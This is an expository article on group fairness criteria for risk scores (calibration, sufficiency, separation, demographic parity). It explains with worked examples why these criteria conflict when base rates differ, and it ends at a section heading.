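# Why a risk score calibrated in every group fails separation and demographic parity when base rates differ

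## Risk scores, base rates and four tests of group fairness

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a person is to have some yes-or-no outcome, such as defaulting on a loan, being arrested again or developing a disease. Banks, courts and hospitals use these scores to decide whom to lend to, whom to release before trial and whom to treat. In the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) trace the question of whether a score works equally well for different groups to research on educational and employment testing in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers have since proposed dozens of statistical fairness criteria, most of them variants of a few basic ones.

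Analysts often encounter this problem as a complaint that a score flags many more harmless people in one group than in another, and they have to say whether the model is at fault. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial score of defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica criticised it for producing more false alarms about black defendants than about white ones. A badly built model can produce such a gap, but so can a model that passes the check most people would think of first, which is whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

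### From a score to a decision

Y is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else. X is the set of features the model uses, such as age or past defaults, S is the score, and A is the person's group. The base rate, or prevalence, of group a is the share of its members who have the outcome, P(Y = 1 | A = a).

The decision-maker turns the score into a decision by flagging everyone whose score reaches a threshold. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive it for detention before trial. If a detention does harm c and preventing a crime has benefit b, then detaining a person whose risk is r has an average net benefit of rb − c, which is positive when r exceeds c/b. Someone who considers the benefit of preventing a crime to be twice the harm of a detention should therefore detain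 at a risk of 50% or more. This threshold doesn't depend on the person's group, which is a large part of the case for using one threshold for everybody.

Flagging people on the strength of a probability leads to mistakes of two kinds. A false positive is a flagged person who does not have the outcome, and a false negative is an unflagged person who does. The corresponding rates are:

- false positive rate: the share flagged among people without the outcome, P(flagged | Y = 0);
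- false negative rate: the share not flagged among people with the outcome, P(not flagged | Y = 1);
- true positive rate: the share flagged among people with the outcome, which is 1 minus the false negative rate.

"Positive" means having the outcome, even if it is unwelcome. If a lender predicts repayment instead of default, false positives become false negatives and vice versa, which Barocas and colleagues call a frequent source of confusion.

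The choice of denominator causes more confusion than the names do. "The score flags more harmless people in this group" may mean that a harmless member of the group is more likely to be flagged, which is a higher false positive rate. It may also mean that a larger share of the flagged people are harmless, which is a lower positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who have the outcome). The same data can show a wide gap between groups on one reading and none on the other.

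### The best possible score

Some mistakes are nobody's fault, because the features do not settle the outcome. If seven in ten people with exactly the same record go on to default, no rule that sees only the record can pick out the other three. The most it can do is give all ten a score of 0.7. Doing this for every combination of features and group gives the best possible score:

E[Y | X, A]

which is the share of people with the outcome among all those with the same features in the same group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, call it the calibrated Bayes score and use it as the benchmark for every other score. They point out that it predicts perfectly only when the features and the group together determine the outcome.

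The formula includes group membership because people with the same features can have different risks depending on their group. In many jurisdictions, for example, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so an estimate that ignores sex will be too high for women. The score is also "best" only relative to the available features. If a useful feature is added, the ten people with the same record may split into some at 0.9 and some at 0.4. A score of 0.7 therefore describes a set of people who look identical in the data, not a fixed property of any one of them.

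### The four tests

**Calibration within groups.** Among people of any one group who get score s, a share s has the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and group a.

If a risk score is calibrated in a group, about 60 of every 100 people in that group who score 0.6 will have the outcome. This matters in practice because, as Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Fairness and Calibration*, a judge would have an incentive to take race into account when reading a score if the same score corresponded to different risks for black and white defendants.

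The best possible score is always calibrated within each group. Members of a group with a best possible score of 0.7 may have different records, but each of those records corresponds to a 70% risk in that group, so 70% of these members have the outcome. But a calibrated score is not necessarily a good one. Giving every member of a group the group's base rate is perfectly calibrated, yet it does not distinguish between them.

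**Sufficiency.** Once the score is known, group membership tells nothing more about the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s).

Under this weaker condition, people with the same score s must have the same outcome rate in every group, but that rate need not equal s. A user can then interpret the score without knowing the person's group. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example where the condition fails, using COMPAS scores (which run from 1 to 10) from Broward County, Florida. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A woman with a seven had roughly the same risk as a man with a five. Anecdotally, some judges mentally discount women's scores.

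**Separation.** Among people with the same outcome, the score does not depend on the group:

P(S = s | Y = y, A = a) = P(S = s | Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For yes-or-no decisions, separation means equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named this equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and Chouldechova (2017) calls it error rate balance in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The complaint the analyst received is based on this test. The moral intuition, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) put it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, is that harmless people in one group who get consistently higher scores than harmless people in another "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores." The test also draws attention to whom the mistakes harm. Its weakness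 is that it depends on the outcome variable, Y. If the records behind Y reflect an existing injustice, error rates measured against Y will reflect it too, even when they are equal across groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a weaker form of separation. Balance for the positive class requires equal average scores across groups among people with the outcome, and balance for the negative class requires the same among people without it. Even when these averages are equal, a threshold can flag people in the two groups at different rates. Suppose everyone without the outcome scores 0.4 in one group, while in the other group half of them score 0.1 and half score 0.7. Both averages are 0.4, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of these people in the first group and half of them in the second.

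**Demographic parity.** The score does not depend on the group at all:

P(S = s | A = a) = P(S = s).

Demographic parity requires decisions to flag the same share of each group. The usual argument for it is that all groups have an equal claim to what is being distributed. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer can meet the test by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. They also object that when base rates differ, even a perfect prediction fails the test, because flagging exactly the people who have the outcome means flagging a larger share of one group.

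*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) distinguishes between testing a score and testing the decisions based on it. If a score satisfies separation or demographic parity, so does any decision made by applying a single threshold to it. This is not true of sufficiency, because a threshold treats everyone above it the same. If the flagged people in one group mostly scored 0.9 and those in the other mostly scored 0.6, the outcome will occur at different rates among the flagged people in each group, even though the score is calibrated in both.

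For decisions, the relevant condition is predictive parity, which requires that the same share of people flagged as high risk have the outcome in each group. Benger and Ligett's version also requires equal outcome rates across groups among people not flagged. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) attribute a common misreading of the literature to checking calibration on the score and separation on the decisions, then treating the two results as if they concerned the same object.

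### Two meanings of "calibration"

The older papers use "calibration" in two senses. Chouldechova calls a score well-calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whatever their group, which is sufficiency. Corbett-Davies and Goel use the word in the same sense, as does *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), which also calls the condition "test fairness". Kleinberg and colleagues and Pleiss and colleagues use the strict sense, in which a score of 0.7 must correspond to a 70% outcome rate. Liu and colleagues noticed the clash and gave the two conditions separate names, which is safer.

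| Test | What must match across groups | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | The outcome rate at each score, which must also equal the score | Calibration by group, group calibration |
| Sufficiency | The outcome rate at each score | Calibration, test fairness, equal calibration |
| Separation | The spread of scores among people with the same outcome | Equalized odds, error rate balance (for decisions) |
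| Demographic parity | The spread of scores in the whole group | Independence, statistical parity |

The two senses can differ widely. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an extreme case in which each person's true risk r is reported as 1 − r. The riskiest people then get the lowest scores, so anyone who acted on the scores would decide badly. Yet the reversed score satisfies sufficiency whenever the true risk does, since a reported 0.3 goes with a 70% outcome rate in every group.

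An analyst can calibrate any sufficient score by replacing each score value with the outcome rate observed at that value. Sufficiency means that this rate is the same in every group, so one conversion table works for everybody. If two old values have the same rate, they merge into one new value, and the people who share it still have the outcome at that rate in each group. The new score is therefore calibrated within groups. In the upside-down example, 0.3 becomes 0.7, which is the true risk. For a tool that reports marks from 1 to 10, the table might turn an 8 into 0.7. Calibration within groups always implies sufficiency, and relabelling makes any sufficient score calibrated, so Barocas and colleagues treat the two as essentially equivalent. If sufficiency fails, no single table can calibrate the score in every group.

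### A worked example

In this example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. (In the formulas, A stands for group membership; here it names one of the groups.) The outcome occurs in 50% of group A and 30% of group B. The score takes only two values, 0.7 and 0.2, and the decision-maker flags everyone who scores 0.7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
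| Outcome rate at score 0.7 | 420 of 600 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Outcome rate at score 0.2 | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |
| True positive rate | 420 of 500 (84%) | 140 of 300 (46.7%) |
| Average score, people with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Average score, people without it | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The score is calibrated in both A and B. In each group, exactly 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome, and exactly 20% of those who score 0.2 do, so the score satisfies sufficiency. The decision also satisfies predictive parity. Because there are only two score values, everyone flagged has a score of 0.7, and 30% of the flagged people in each group don't have the outcome.

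The score fails the other tests by a wide margin. It flags three times as many people in group A as in group B. A harmless member of A is about four times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of B, so the complaint the analyst received is accurate. However, the score misses 53.3% of the people in B who have the outcome, compared with 16% in A. Which group has more reason to object depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to detention, harmless people in A have more reason to object because they are more likely to be detained by mistake. If it leads to treatment, the people who lose out are mostly those in B who needed it but weren't flagged.

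These differences arise because a larger share of group A scores 0.7, not because the score means something different in each group. That score goes to 60% of group A and 20% of group B. In both groups, three in ten people who score 0.7 are harmless.

The analyst might still suspect the model, since it uses only two score values. A richer set of features might separate the 180 people flagged in group A without the outcome from the 420 who have it. With perfect foresight, the model would flag exactly 500 people in A and 300 in B, and the error rates would be zero in both groups. No real model predicts perfectly, but could a better one stay calibrated in both groups and also give people with the same outcome the same scores, regardless of group?

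## Which tests can be passed together, and which cannot

When base rates differ, a better model could satisfy both calibration and separation only by predicting perfectly. If a calibrated score makes mistakes, people with the same outcome will have different average scores in the two groups, for at least one of the two outcomes. The other pairs of tests also conflict, but each pair has different exceptions, which matter when judging whether a gap was avoidable. The table assumes that base rates differ.

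| Pair of tests | When both can hold |
|---|---|
| Calibration within groups, or sufficiency, and demographic parity | Never |
| Calibration within groups and balance for both classes | Only if the score predicts perfectly |
| Sufficiency and separation | Only if the score tells the two outcomes apart without error |
| Predictive parity and equal error rates, at one threshold | Only if all flagged people have the outcome, or none do |
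| Separation and demographic parity | Only if the score is unrelated to the outcome |

The proofs share one piece of bookkeeping. Call a group's base rate q, the average score of its members without the outcome x, and the average score of its members with the outcome y. Then

average score of the group = (1 − q)x + qy

because a share 1 − q of the group averages x and a share q averages y. This is true of any score, good or bad. Calibration sets the average on the left equal to q. Demographic parity makes that average the same in every group, and separation makes x and y the same in every group.

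### Calibration and demographic parity

If a score is calibrated in a group, its average in that group equals the group's base rate. Among the people in the group who score s, a share s has the outcome, so their scores add up to the number of them who have it. Adding up over all values of s gives the number of people in the group with the outcome, and dividing by the size of the group gives the base rate. In the worked example, 600 people in group A score 0.7 and 400 score 0.2, so their scores add up to 420 + 80 = 500, the number of people in A who have the outcome. Any calibrated score therefore averages 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B, whatever features it uses.

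Demographic parity requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so no calibrated score can satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ. Even a perfect predictor fails, which Hardt and colleagues raised as an objection to demographic parity.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that narrowing the gap between the two groups' average scores, even without closing it, introduces a calibration error equal to the reduction. To shrink the gap from 0.2 to 0.05, a modeller has to understate A's risk relative to B's by 0.15 on average.

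The argument also covers sufficiency. The conversion table described earlier turns the marks of any sufficient score into calibrated ones, whose average in each group is that group's base rate. If the original marks had the same distribution in both groups, the converted marks would too, and the base rates would have to be equal. Equal averages of the original marks would not be enough, because the marks of a merely sufficient score are arbitrary labels whose averages can match even when the base rates differ.

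A rule can meet both demographic parity and predictive parity if predictive parity compares only the flagged people. Suppose the decision-maker in the worked example flags 200 people in each group, choosing A's 200 at random from the 600 who score 0.7. The rule then flags 20% of each group, and 70% of the flagged people in each group have the outcome, so it meets both tests. The groups still differ among the people not flagged, of whom 45% have the outcome in A (360 of 800) and 20% in B (160 of 800). The rule therefore fails Benger and Ligett's stricter version of predictive parity, which also compares the people not flagged.

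### Calibration and separation

For this pair, Kleinberg and colleagues need only the weaker form of separation, balance for the positive and negative class. Since a calibrated score averages q, the bookkeeping equation becomes

(1 − q)x + qy = q.

For a given base rate this is a straight line: it lists every combination of x and y that a calibrated score can have in that group. The two groups in the worked example lie on their lines, as they must:

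- group A: 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.5;
- group B: 0.7 × 0.243 + 0.3 × 0.433 = 0.3.

Solving for y gives y = 1 − ((1 − q)/q)x, which is y = 1 − x in group A and y = 1 − 2.33x in group B. The lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1, because B's line falls faster than A's.

Balance for both classes means that x and y are the same in the two groups, so both groups must be at the point where their lines cross, x = 0, y = 1. There, people without the outcome have an average score of 0 and people with it have an average of 1. Because scores range from 0 to 1, this is possible only if everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

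In the picture, a calibrated score that gives everyone in a group the same value sits at x = y = q, which is (0.5, 0.5) for A and (0.3, 0.3) for B. As predictions improve, each group moves up its own line towards the corner the lines share. One of the two balance conditions may hold before they reach it. For example, if new features moved group A to x = 0.243, y = 0.757, people without the outcome would have the same average score in both groups, but people with the outcome would average 0.757 in A and 0.433 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues left open the question of when a calibrated score can satisfy just one balance condition.

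Their Theorem 1.1 states the result generally. Each person has a set of features, and a known share of the people with each set has the outcome. A scoring method sorts people into bins by their features, possibly with some randomness, and gives each bin a score. If any such method is calibrated within groups and balanced for both classes, then either the features determine everyone's outcome or the two groups have equal base rates.

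The theorem takes the true risks as known, so neither more data about the same features nor a better algorithm would remove the conflict. It applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a model's, because it does not depend on how the scores are produced. It also holds whether or not the method sees group membership, since the features may reveal it completely. Whether perfect prediction is possible depends on the data, not on the modeller's skill.

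Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions together, but don't guarantee it. The two lines then coincide, but the groups can still sit at different points on the line. Suppose both base rates are 50%, but the features are more informative in one group than in the other. The best possible score might then average 0.2 for people without the outcome and 0.8 for people with it in one group, but 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. Giving everyone a score of 0.5 would pass every test, but the score couldn't distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

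Kleinberg and colleagues work out when a useful balanced score exists, meaning a calibrated score that makes some distinctions and gives people with the outcome the same average score in both groups. A calibrated score favours a group if people with the outcome average higher there than in the other group. If one calibrated score that makes some distinctions favours the first group and another favours the second, some random split of the population between the two scores gives a balanced score. If every such score favours the same group, no useful balanced score exists. A balanced score also predicts less well than the best possible score, unless the best possible score is already balanced. If people with identical features must all get the same score, which rules out random assignment, deciding whether a useful balanced score exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves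 every case efficiently.

The result also holds for sufficiency and full separation. If a set of marks satisfies separation, any relabelling of them does too, so separation still holds when the marks are converted to calibrated scores. Those scores must then be perfect, which means each mark goes only to people with the outcome or only to people without it. Barocas and colleagues prove the conflict assuming that the score makes errors. Matsui Smola and Smola drop that assumption and show that a perfect score is the only exception.

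No real score is exactly calibrated or exactly balanced, so one might hope that scores which nearly pass all three tests are common. Theorem 1.2 of Kleinberg and colleagues rules this out in a loose sense. If all three conditions hold to within a relative error ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or people with the outcome average at least 1 − f(ε) in each group, where f(ε) shrinks to zero along with ε. The theorem itself says only that such a function exists. The proof supplies one:

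f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

At a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105, so scores can pass all three tests only if the base rates are within 10.5 percentage points of each other or the average score among people with the outcome is at least 0.895.

The theorem is a weak guide to the gaps in any particular score. In the worked example the base rates differ by 0.2, and f reaches 0.2 at a tolerance of about 2.6%, so the theorem shows only that at least one condition must be off by about 2.6% or more. Scores actually average 43% higher in A than in B among people with the outcome, and 56% higher among people without it. Matsui Smola and Smola give a simpler bound in ordinary differences. If a calibrated score's averages differ between the groups by at most t within each outcome class, its average error (the distance between score and outcome) is at most t divided by the difference in base rates. With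 base rates 0.2 apart, gaps of no more than 0.01 would require an average error of 0.05 or less, which few real scores could achieve.

### Predictive parity and equal error rates

Chouldechova starts from decisions instead of scores. The worked example gives these counts at its single threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the outcome | 420 | 80 |
| Group A, without it | 180 | 320 |
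| Group B, with the outcome | 140 | 160 |
| Group B, without it | 60 | 640 |

Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group of N people, qN have the outcome, and the rule flags a share 1 − FNR of them. That makes (1 − FNR)qN true positives. Among the flagged people a share PPV has the outcome, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. In the example this ratio is 0.3/0.7, or three false alarms for every seven correct flags, in both groups. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − q)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

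FPR = q/(1 − q) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Chouldechova writes this identity with p as the base rate. It gives 1 × 0.429 × 0.84 = 0.36 in group A and 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.467 = 0.086 in group B, which match the rates in the worked example.

If a rule has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate in both groups, the only term on the right-hand side that differs is q/(1 − q), the odds of the outcome, which is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B. The false positive rate must therefore be 7/3, or about 2.3, times as high in A. In the example it is 4.2 times as high, because the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags is also 1.8 times as large in A as in B.

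The decision-maker could remove that second factor by flagging only 333 of the 600 people in A who score 0.7, again by lot. The rule would then catch about 233 of the 500 people in A who have the outcome, or 46.7%, as in B. Of the people flagged, 70% would still have the outcome. But the rule would also flag about 100 of the 500 people in A without the outcome, or 20%, against 8.6% in B. The ratio of these last two rates is 7/3, and no choice of whom to flag can reduce it while the other two rates stay equal across the groups.

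Chouldechova's result has a looser exception than Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, one that does not require perfect prediction. A very cautious rule might flag only people who have the outcome and miss the same share of people with the outcome in each group. It would pass both tests, because its positive predictive value would be 1 and its false positive rate 0 in both groups, and its false negative rates would be equal. The outcome rate among unflagged people would still differ between the groups. If the rule missed half of those with the outcome in each group, 33% of the unflagged people in A would have the outcome (250 of 750), against 18% in B (150 of 850).

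Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, sorts the usual measures for yes-or-no predictions into three sets:

- outcome rates among the people flagged and among those not flagged;
- error rates among people with the outcome and among those without it;
- the number of people flagged for each person who has the outcome.

When base rates differ and the rule makes both kinds of mistake, equalizing every measure in one set leaves differences in both of the other sets. However, one measure from each set can still be equal across groups. The lottery that flags 333 people in A has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate as the rule in B, and both rules flag two people for every three who have the outcome. A vendor could truthfully report that these three figures are equal, even though people in A who don't have the outcome face more than twice the risk of a false alarm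 as their counterparts in B.

The theorem about scores and the identity about decisions are easy to confuse. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem compares average scores and does not involve a threshold. Chouldechova's identity applies at a single threshold and holds whether or not the underlying score is calibrated. Calibration also does not guarantee predictive parity, because the positive predictive value of a calibrated score at a threshold is the average score of everyone above it. That average can differ between groups, as in the earlier case of flagged people scoring 0.9 and 0.6.

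The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example of a score that is calibrated in each group and has equal error rates at a threshold, although the base rates differ. There are two groups of 50 people, and 40 have the outcome in group 1 and 10 in group 2. A rule flags everyone with the outcome, plus 2 of the 10 people without it in group 1 and 8 of the 40 in group 2. The true positive rate is therefore 100% and the false positive rate 20% in both groups. Each flagged person's score is the outcome rate among the flagged people in their group, which is 40/42 (about 0.95) in group 1 and 10/18 (about 0.56) in group 2. Everyone else scores 0. This score is calibrated within each group, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the same people as the rule.

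So a calibrated score can have equal error rates at a threshold even when the base rates are 80% and 20%. The score in this example still fails predictive parity, as Chouldechova's identity requires, because 95% of the people flagged in group 1 have the outcome, against 56% in group 2. It also fails balance for both classes, since people with the outcome average 0.95 in group 1 and 0.56 in group 2, and people without it average 0.19 and 0.11. The equality of error rates also depends on the threshold. At 0.6, the rule would still flag everyone with the outcome in group 1 but nobody in group 2. When base rates differ, any imperfect calibrated score must have unequal error rates at some threshold, because equal error rates at every threshold would amount to separation. According to the post, exact equality is unlikely in practice even at one threshold, since a real model rarely distinguishes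 between people equally well in both groups.

### Separation and demographic parity

The remaining pair does not involve calibration at all. For a decision, the bookkeeping equation says that the share of a group that the rule flags is (1 − q) × FPR + q × TPR, where TPR is the true positive rate. If both error rates are the same in the two groups, the shares flagged differ by

(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

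This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the rule is as likely to flag a harmless person as anyone else, so it does no better than chance.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work through a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants it expects to repay on time. Here the outcome is repayment, and a flag is welcome. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repaid on time (33%), and of 2,000 young workers, 200 did (10%). The bank has three options, none of them comfortable:

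| Rule | Preselected (experienced / young) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| Equal shares | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |
| Lottery | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |

Their proof again uses crossing lines. If the bank preselects a share c of each group, each group's error rates lie on the line (1 − q) × FPR + q × TPR = c. The slope depends on the base rate as it does for calibrated scores, but these lines cross at FPR = TPR = c, where prediction is worthless, instead of at perfect prediction.

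The same argument works for a score when applied at every threshold. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, with unequal base rates, a score satisfying both separation and demographic parity has the same distribution among people with the outcome as among people without it. Kleinberg and colleagues had noted the conflict in passing, but they stated that if groups have equal average scores within both classes, their overall averages always differ. This overlooks the case where everyone gets the same score, such as 0.4, which makes the groups' averages equal within each class and overall.

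Matsui Smola and Smola prove a bound for rules that nearly satisfy both demographic parity and separation. It uses the sum of two gaps between the groups: the gap in the share flagged, and the larger of the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). In each group, TPR minus FPR can be at most this sum divided by the difference in base rates. For example, if base rates differ by 20 percentage points and a rule's TPR is 50 points above its FPR, the two gaps must add up to at least 10 points.

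This conflict matters in practice because demographic parity is the one test that needs no data on outcomes. According to Bargh and colleagues, an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights checks whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. They prove that this is the same as demographic parity. An organisation may pass this check with very unequal error rates, as in the second row of the table, or fail it with equal error rates, as in the first. Bargh and colleagues therefore recommend looking into base rates before relying on the result, even if they have to be estimated.

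### Earlier proofs and longer lists

Psychologists who studied entrance and hiring tests had found most of these conflicts by 1971. Cleary (1966, 1968) examined how well the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted black and white students' grades, in two papers with the main title *Test Bias*. Cleary called a test biased if its predictions for a subgroup were consistently too high or too low, which is close to a failure of sufficiency. The test passed at two of three colleges, and at the third it predicted higher grades for black students than they achieved. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts what followed. Robert Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected for each person who would succeed should be the same in every group, which is the third of Miconi's sets. Richard Darlington then restated each definition as the correlation it allows between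 a fair test and group membership. Suppose group and outcome correlate at 0.2, and test and outcome at 0.5. The correlation between test and group must then be 0.4 under Cleary's definition, 0.2 under Thorndike's, 0.1 under a forerunner of separation and 0 under demographic parity. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with the group. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions 45 years later, although Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that Darlington's formulas also need normally distributed data. Research on the question largely stopped after 1976, without agreement on which definition to use.

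Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of tests can settle whether a model treats two groups alike, though their theorem is weaker than it sounds. Each test compares the average of some quantity between the groups, such as the share flagged. If the groups' features have different distributions, some other comparison will come out unequal, however many come out equal. For example, two groups may have the same average income, but incomes in one may be more spread out. Comparing the average squared incomes reveals this, but if those also match, the average cubed incomes may still differ.

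The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, and each test as a direction in that space. The groups get equal results on a test when its direction is perpendicular to the vector. If they get equal results on every test on the list, the vector's own direction gives another test, perpendicular to all the others, on which their results must differ. The proof does not require unequal base rates.

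The pairwise results show that certain pairs of tests, which people have reasons to care about, cannot both hold. Here the failing test may be one that nobody has any reason to care about, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept that its relevance depends on the application. A good list of tests can also be short. To account for 90% of the squared difference between two groups' features, they needed 2 well-chosen comparisons for black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a standard income dataset, and 30 for white and non-white respondents in Californian census data.

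## When ordinary training produces a score calibrated in every group

Training a model only to predict well, with no fairness constraint, often produces a score that is nearly calibrated and sufficient in every group. Liu and colleagues explain that the best possible score is calibrated within groups, so a score close to it must be nearly calibrated too. They show that the better a score predicts, the tighter the bound on its calibration and sufficiency gaps. The bound is small only when the score predicts almost as well as the best score that uses each person's group, and some models fall short of that even with unlimited data.

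### Why good prediction keeps the gaps small

A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. Under the squared loss, (S − Y)², the penalty for a score of 0.7 is 0.09 if the person has the outcome and 0.49 if not. Ordinary training searches a class of models for the one with the lowest average loss on the training data, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

The best possible score still has some loss unless the outcome is perfectly predictable. In the worked example, where the features separate people with a 70% risk from people with a 20% risk, the best score has an average squared loss of 0.18. A model that gave everybody 0.4, the combined base rate of the two groups, would have an average squared loss of 0.24. The difference, 0.06, is that model's excess risk.

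Liu and colleagues measure how far a score is from passing each test by averaging over people:

- calibration gap = E|S − P(Y = 1 | S, A)|
- sufficiency gap = E|P(Y = 1 | S) − P(Y = 1 | S, A)|

The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among members of the same group with the same score. The sufficiency gap replaces the score with the outcome rate among everyone who has it, whatever their group. According to Theorem 2.3, neither gap can be larger than

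4 × √(excess risk / κ)

where κ depends on how sharply the loss penalises a score for moving away from the truth. For squared loss κ is 1. The theorem holds for any score, however the developer obtained it. Training matters only because it lowers the excess risk.

For squared loss, the proof for the calibration gap is short and gives a constant of 1 instead of 4. We write S* for the best possible score.

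1. The excess risk equals E[(S − S*)²]. To see this, split the error S − Y into (S − S*) + (S* − Y) and square it. Among people with the same features and group, S − S* is fixed and S* − Y averages zero, so the cross term disappears. What remains is E[(S − S*)²] plus the loss of the best possible score.
2. Among members of a group who score s, the outcome rate is the average of S*. Its distance from s is therefore at most the average of |S − S*| among these people. Averaging over all scores and groups shows that the calibration gap is at most E|S − S*|.
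3. An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance. The calibration gap is therefore at most √(excess risk).

A score with an excess risk of 0.0025, for example, is off by at most 0.05 on average.

The same limit, with constant 1, also applies to the sufficiency gap. At any given score, the overall outcome rate is the single number with the smallest average squared distance from the groups' rates, so the score itself can't be closer to them.

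This argument resolves an inconsistency in the paper. For a single group that makes up a share p of the population, Theorem 2.3 gives a limit of 2 × √(excess risk / (pκ)), but the appendix proof for sufficiency ends with a 4 in place of the 2. Both limits hold, because a constant of 1 is enough in each.

The value of κ for logistic loss (also called log loss) depends on the base of the logarithm. Liu and colleagues give 2/log 2, about 2.89, which is right for base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, which most software uses, κ is 2. Using the larger value with a natural-log loss gives a limit about 17% too low.

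### Where excess risk comes from

For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess risk into three parts that add up exactly:

- the loss of the trained model minus the loss of the best model in its class, which reflects too little data;
- the loss of the best model in the class minus the loss of the best score that uses only the features, which reflects too simple a class;
- the loss of the best score that uses only the features minus the loss of the best possible score, which reflects group information missing from the features.

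More data shrinks the first part and leaves the other two alone.

If the model class is too simple, scores can be miscalibrated even with one group and unlimited data. Suppose a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and the true risks are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. Logistic regression must fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these risks, so its scores are about 0.04, 0.22 and 0.64. The calibration gap is 0.078, just under the limit of 0.083 implied by the excess risk. A model that could treat the three values separately would have no gap.

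The third part is the failure most relevant to fairness. Suppose the model in the worked example has no features, so the best it can do is give everyone 0.4. The best possible score that uses only group membership is each group's base rate, 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B. The model's excess risk is therefore 0.1² = 0.01. Its score is 0.1 too low for everyone in A and 0.1 too high for everyone in B, so the calibration gap is 0.1. This is exactly √0.01, so the constant 1 in the limit cannot be improved.

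Yet this score satisfies separation and demographic parity, because it is the same for everyone. An analyst who checked only those two criteria would find nothing wrong, even though the score understates the risk of half the population by ten percentage points. To fix this, the developer has to add group membership, or features that carry the same information, because more records or a more flexible model would not help. The model can then give 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B, which makes the score calibrated in each group but violates separation and demographic parity.

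Missing group information matters only if the group still helps predict the outcome once the features are known, as sex does in the earlier example of men and women with similar criminal histories.

A large excess risk does not prove that a score is badly calibrated. Suppose now that the features in the worked example are available, so that the best possible score is 0.7 or 0.2:

| Score | Excess risk | Limit on calibration gap | Actual calibration gap |
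|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.2, depending on the features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The group's base rate (0.5 or 0.3) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.4 for everyone | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The base-rate score predicts almost as badly as the constant one, but it is perfectly calibrated. All of its excess risk comes from giving the same score to people whose risks differ. Doing this also adds 0.05 to the constant score's excess risk, while miscalibration adds only 0.01.

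An analyst usually can't calculate the limit for a real model either, because nobody knows the loss of the best possible score. The theorem is a reason to expect a good model to be calibrated, but the analyst still has to check each group.

### Why small groups get weaker guarantees

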